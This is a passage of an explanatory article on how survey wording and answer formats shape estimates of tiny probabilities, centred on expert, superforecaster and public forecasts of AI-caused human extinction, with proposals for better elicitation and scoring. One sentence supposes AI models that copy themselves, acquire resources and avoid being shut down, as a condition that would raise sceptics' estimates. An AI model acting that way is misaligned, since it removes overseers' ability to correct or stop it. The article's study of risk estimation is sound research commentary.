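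The scale strongly affected the estimates, and the comparisons did not reduce this effect. The comparisons did make people less likely to greatly overestimate rare events, but they had less effect on estimates for more common hazards. Persoskie and Downs also found no sign that the comparisons made people's numbers agree better with their ratings of the same risks on other scales. This is a reason for caution about the institute's follow-up, because a list of reference events can spread answers over a wider range without bringing them closer to what people believe.

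Their experiments don't settle the dispute about the institute's survey, because neither of their two scales was a percentage and the hazards were familiar, with known death rates. A commenter on the announcement who thought the examples were the more likely cause proposed a more direct test using two versions of the survey. One would keep the rare events but write them as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning and 0.00001% for a newborn becoming president. The other would keep "1 in X" but use only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

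Adding the two remaining combinations gives a fully crossed experiment, which pairs each format with each set of examples. The two explanations then imply different results.

| Version of the survey | If the examples caused the fall | If the format caused the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, common examples | High estimates | High estimates |
| Percentages, rare examples | Low estimates | High estimates |
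| 1 in X, common examples | High estimates | Low estimates |
| 1 in X, rare examples (as in the institute's follow-up) | Low estimates | Low estimates |

If both matter, the two middle versions should produce estimates in between. With all four versions, researchers could also check whether rare examples have a stronger effect in one format than the other. That seems likely, because writing a probability below one in a million as a percentage means counting zeros after a decimal point.

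The researchers would need to assign new respondents to the versions at random and have each person answer only once, so that no one revises an earlier answer. Two more versions without examples would show the effect of each format on its own. Including a fairly common risk would also help distinguish rounding from an effect of the scale's range.

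## Expert estimates of AI risk and better ways to ask for them

Debates about AI risk rarely turn on what the public thinks. They turn on estimates from experts and skilled forecasters, and the institute collected both in the tournament, as percentages. For human extinction caused by AI, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts gave these medians:

| Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' |
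|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Many of these people were willing to use numbers far below 1%. At least half of the superforecasters put the risk by 2030 at one in a million or less. Their answers for 2100 spanned about 11 orders of magnitude, and some were below one in a million. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) counted 7 forecasts of exactly zero among 163 from the whole tournament, 6 of them by superforecasters. Grilo supposes that they meant "astronomically low". Without the zeros, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%.

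So the superforecasters' medians can't result from people treating 1% as the smallest number available, but the response format may still have affected them. A person who types 0.001% may feel that the two zeros after the decimal point already make the number extreme, and might give a much smaller one after reading that lightning kills 1 person in 300,000.

The two groups also disagree more, in relative terms, where the numbers are smaller. This may simply be because they disagree about timing. In a later project that Karger describes in Rodriguez and Harris, 22 people debated AI risk at length. The worried group put extinction by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, but for a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years the figures were 40% and 30%. Alternatively, forecasters who agree that something is very unlikely may have no shared sense of how small a number to write. But the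 sceptics, at least, said that their 0.1% would rise to 1% if independent testers found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They would probably not have worked that out if they had used 0.1% only as a polite way of saying "no".

The published margins of error can't show whether the percent format inflated the answers. One reader of the institute's announcement noted that the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was narrow, with an upper bound only about twice the lower one. But that interval shows how much the median might change with a different sample of forecasters. If the percent format raised everyone's answer tenfold, both bounds would rise tenfold too, and the upper would still be about twice the lower.

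### Does expertise protect against the effect?

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that an effect much smaller than a drop of six orders of magnitude could still matter. If the 1-in-X format lowered the superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the medians for 2100 would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, and the well-known disagreement between the groups would disappear.

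The commenter made up those drops to illustrate the point, but even a smaller, tenfold drop would bring the experts' 3% down to 0.3%, which is below the superforecasters' current estimate.

Having prior views is also a weaker defence against format effects than it sounds. People who work on AI risk mostly share their estimates as percentages, so the same format may have influenced the "5%" an expert already has in mind. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which such estimates circulate widely. Professional experience protected Italian doctors from the 1-in-X effect, but it didn't stop forensic clinicians from more than halving their estimates of violence when the answer scale changed.

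The obvious test is to give experts and superforecasters the same reference events and 1-in-X question that the public got. Karger said the institute had not done this as of September 2024.

### The survey of AI researchers

The most widely quoted estimate of AI risk from AI researchers is 5%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

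Confusion about tiny numbers can distort the median much more than the mean. Half of the answers were 5% or lower, so replacing them all with zeros would lower the mean by at most 2.5 percentage points, to no less than 13.7%. The mean depends mainly on whether the researchers who wrote 30% or 50% meant it.

Grace and colleagues asked two other random groups slightly different questions. The median was again 5% for extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years, but 10% for these outcomes resulting from humans' inability to control AI. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction. This twofold difference is tiny compared with the effect in the public survey, but it shows that wording affects AI researchers' estimates of this risk.

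Wording also affects experts' timelines. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave others fixed years and asked for the probabilities. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. The combined forecast was 2047 when the question was about automating all tasks, but 2116 when it was about automating all *occupations*. The questions differed in other small ways, so framing may not explain the whole gap, but an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and nobody has a good explanation for a difference of almost 70 years.

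Katja Grace, who leads the survey, discusses the institute's result in an *FAQ* for AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey. She doubts that researchers who answer 5% mean a minuscule probability, because they would have rounded that to 0% or 1%. If 5% really meant less than 1%, it would also be hard to interpret the many answers of 10% and 50%.

This is a good reply to the idea that people are rounding. It works less well if people pick a position on the scale and then read off the number, as the clinicians seem to have done. In that case, 5% is a natural way to write "low, but not the lowest", and changing the scale would shift the higher answers too.

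Grace's other argument is better. Researchers who had thought hard about the subject give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. If a few examples of rare events were enough to lower people's estimates sharply, these researchers should have met such examples already and should give lower numbers. This doesn't settle the matter, because worry may lead people to think more about AI risk. The same data also weaken the defence based on prior views. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have been reporting a considered opinion.

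Grace adds that the effect had been found only once, as far as Grace knew in October 2025, and that the lower answers might be no more reliable than the higher ones. Both points are fair, but an unreplicated result is a reason to run the experiment again, and a survey that already assigns thousands of researchers to different question wordings is well suited to doing so.

### How newer surveys ask

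Some recent surveys don't let respondents give small probabilities. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience of a talk at Harvard using seven answer bands. The lowest was "Under 5%", which they counted as 2.5% in calculations. If a listener thought the risk was 1 in 30 million, their answer would have been averaged in at 750,000 times that figure. This made little difference to the results for this audience, whose median answer before the talk was already in the 40–60% band, but the same bands would badly distort a survey of sceptics.

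The institute's own panel of AI experts can evidently give finer answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimates were 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1% and 10% if it is rapid.

The panel also forecast a much more likely event, one in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts gave it 62%, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. So the public doesn't give high numbers for everything to do with AI. Their answers may stay too close to the middle of the scale, which would lead them to overestimate rare events and underestimate likely ones, as the Oregon participants did with botulism and heart disease. The public may also know less about what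 AI can do.

Allowing decimals doesn't guarantee small answers, at least from language models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI researchers' question to 241 language models, asking for a number between 0 and 1 with as many decimal places as needed. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys. If so, they are also passing on any error in the human figures while appearing to be an independent source.

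### Better questions

The easiest improvement is to assign respondents to answer formats at random. If researchers ask half of the experts for a percentage and half for "1 in X", they will see how much the format changes the answers, though not which half is right. Medians of 3% and 1 in 40 would be little cause for concern, but if the medians were 3% and 1 in 50,000, the researchers shouldn't report a single headline number.

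Reference events need to range from coin flips to things much rarer than any answer the researchers expect. Risk-ladder experiments suggest that such examples reduce large overestimates of rare hazards. But some of the institute's respondents picked the lowest number on offer, so if the list stops at one in a million, some people will give that answer simply because it is the lowest. Giving respondents different lists would show how many people do this.

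Respondents could also make comparisons before they give any number. Morris describes a method from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive quantities, in which respondents say only whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one. Someone might judge AI extinction more likely than death by lightning (1 in 300,000) but less likely than dying in a car accident (1 in 100). These two easy answers narrow the estimate to a range. They also serve as a check, because someone who then writes 2% has contradicted the second answer. However, respondents must have some idea of how common the known risks are, and telling them brings back the danger of anchoring.

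Stan Pinsent, in a comment on the same post, suggests first asking for an order of magnitude, with bands such as 1% to 10% and 0.1% to 1%. Respondents then wouldn't need to know anything about lightning. Pinsent offers no evidence that this works, and the clinicians' behaviour is a reason for doubt, since people might pick the second-lowest band whatever its range. Researchers could test for that by giving some respondents a longer list of bands.

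Pinsent also proposes showing people what their answers imply. The tournament's figures could be used this way. AI experts gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 and 3% for extinction. A forecaster with those two numbers believes there is roughly a one in four chance that such a catastrophe would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. In a world of 8 billion, more than 99.9999% of humanity would have died. Some experts may well believe this when they see it spelled out, and others will want to change a number.

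### Practice and scoring

All of these methods produce more careful answers, but those answers can still be wrong. To find out which method is most accurate, researchers need questions with known answers, and ordinary forecasting tournaments supply few useful ones. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments fit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

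The way tournaments keep score is also a problem. Under squared-error scoring, a forecaster who reports a probability of *q* loses (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p*, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which exceeds the expected loss from reporting *p* by (*q* − *p*)².

If the true probability is 1 in 100,000 and the forecast is 1%, the penalty is (0.01 − 0.00001)², or about 0.0001. The penalty for saying 60% about a fair coin is (0.6 − 0.5)², or 0.01. So a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of 1,000 about a rare event receives about a hundredth of the penalty for being slightly off about a coin.

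Logarithmic scoring, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is stricter. The expected penalty for the 1% forecast rises to about 0.01, half the penalty for the coin mistake under the same rule. But no scoring rule can make up for the shortage of events. If a forecaster gives 100 independent events a 1% chance each and none happens, the forecasts are still plausible, because this would occur 37% of the time if they were correct. It would take about 300 events, with none happening, to cast doubt on the 1%, and about 300,000 events to tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million.

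A good record on short-run questions is therefore weak evidence of skill with tiny probabilities. This may partly explain why the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's first 38 resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risk. Individual forecasters even did worse than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

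Researchers can test how well people estimate tiny probabilities by asking about risks whose rates are already known and scoring the answers against those rates. Karger's examples include the chance that a falling fridge or a bolt of lightning kills someone. If someone answers 1 in 300 for a 1-in-300,000 risk, researchers can see from that single question that the answer is off by a factor of 1,000. They can also train people by giving them the true figure after each guess.

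Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of the institute, led a large experiment along these lines. In September 2024 Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts than others, but that the team had data from only a few hundred people and didn't know if the result would last. In 2025 the institute listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work. Morris also mentions plans to test top forecasters in simulated worlds where the researchers set the true probabilities.

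Even if one method clearly did best on known risks such as lightning, it might not do best on human extinction, which has no track record. Karger hopes to test methods on questions that become gradually more uncertain. For example, one might ask for the chance that lightning kills a random person in 50 years' time, which depends partly on unknown changes in technology but still has a base rate to start from. If a method keeps its advantage as the questions get more uncertain, that is some reason to trust it on AI, though applying it there would still be an extrapolation.

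### What to do with the numbers now

A $1 billion programme that cut the risk by a tenth would prevent 16 million expected deaths, at about $60 each, if the public's estimate of 2% were right. Under the public's other estimate, 1 in 30 million, it would prevent 27, at about $37 million each.

The decision is less fragile than the estimate, though. A government willing to spend $10 million to prevent a death should fund the programme if the risk is above about 1 in 8 million. If the right answer were 1 in 50,000, the headline would be a thousand times less alarming and the programme would still be a bargain. (All this takes for granted that the programme works, which is another guess.)

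Karger rejects the view that the institute's result is a reason to throw out all such numbers because nobody is good at estimating tiny probabilities. He calls this the pessimistic view and argues that policymakers rely on beliefs about these risks whether or not they write them down. Grace makes much the same point about AI researchers' guesses. Discarding the estimates would leave officials with their own unstated ones, which are open to the same errors and harder to criticise.

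Karger would keep the numbers and add uncertainty to any model that uses them. The high estimate then dominates unless one is almost certain that it is wrong. Someone who gives equal weight to 2% and 1 in 30 million should act on the average of the two, which is 1%, or 80 million expected deaths. Even a person who is 99% sure of the lower figure ends up at about 1 in 5,000, or 1.6 million expected deaths. Both results are well above the midpoint of the two estimates on a logarithmic scale, which is around 1 in 39,000.

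According to Morris, some advocates of the precautionary principle go further and argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller figure as though it were the larger. But if Pinsent is right that people tend to overstate tiny probabilities, their estimates are already cautious. The rule could also apply to almost any new technology, since almost any has some remote chance of disaster. A government that can't tell these chances apart can't decide which technologies deserve precautions, because ranking the dangers requires the same probability judgments that the rule was supposed to replace.

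People may find it easier to rank risks than to estimate their probabilities. Respondents in the public survey continued to attribute about half of the total risk to AI even as their estimates fell sharply. That share could help divide a fixed budget among dangers, but not determine how large the budget should be. Karger also wonders whether people whose risk estimates differ by an order of magnitude might agree on how to respond, such as by making AI companies liable for harm. Surveys could ask about these responses directly and test whether the answers also change with the question format.
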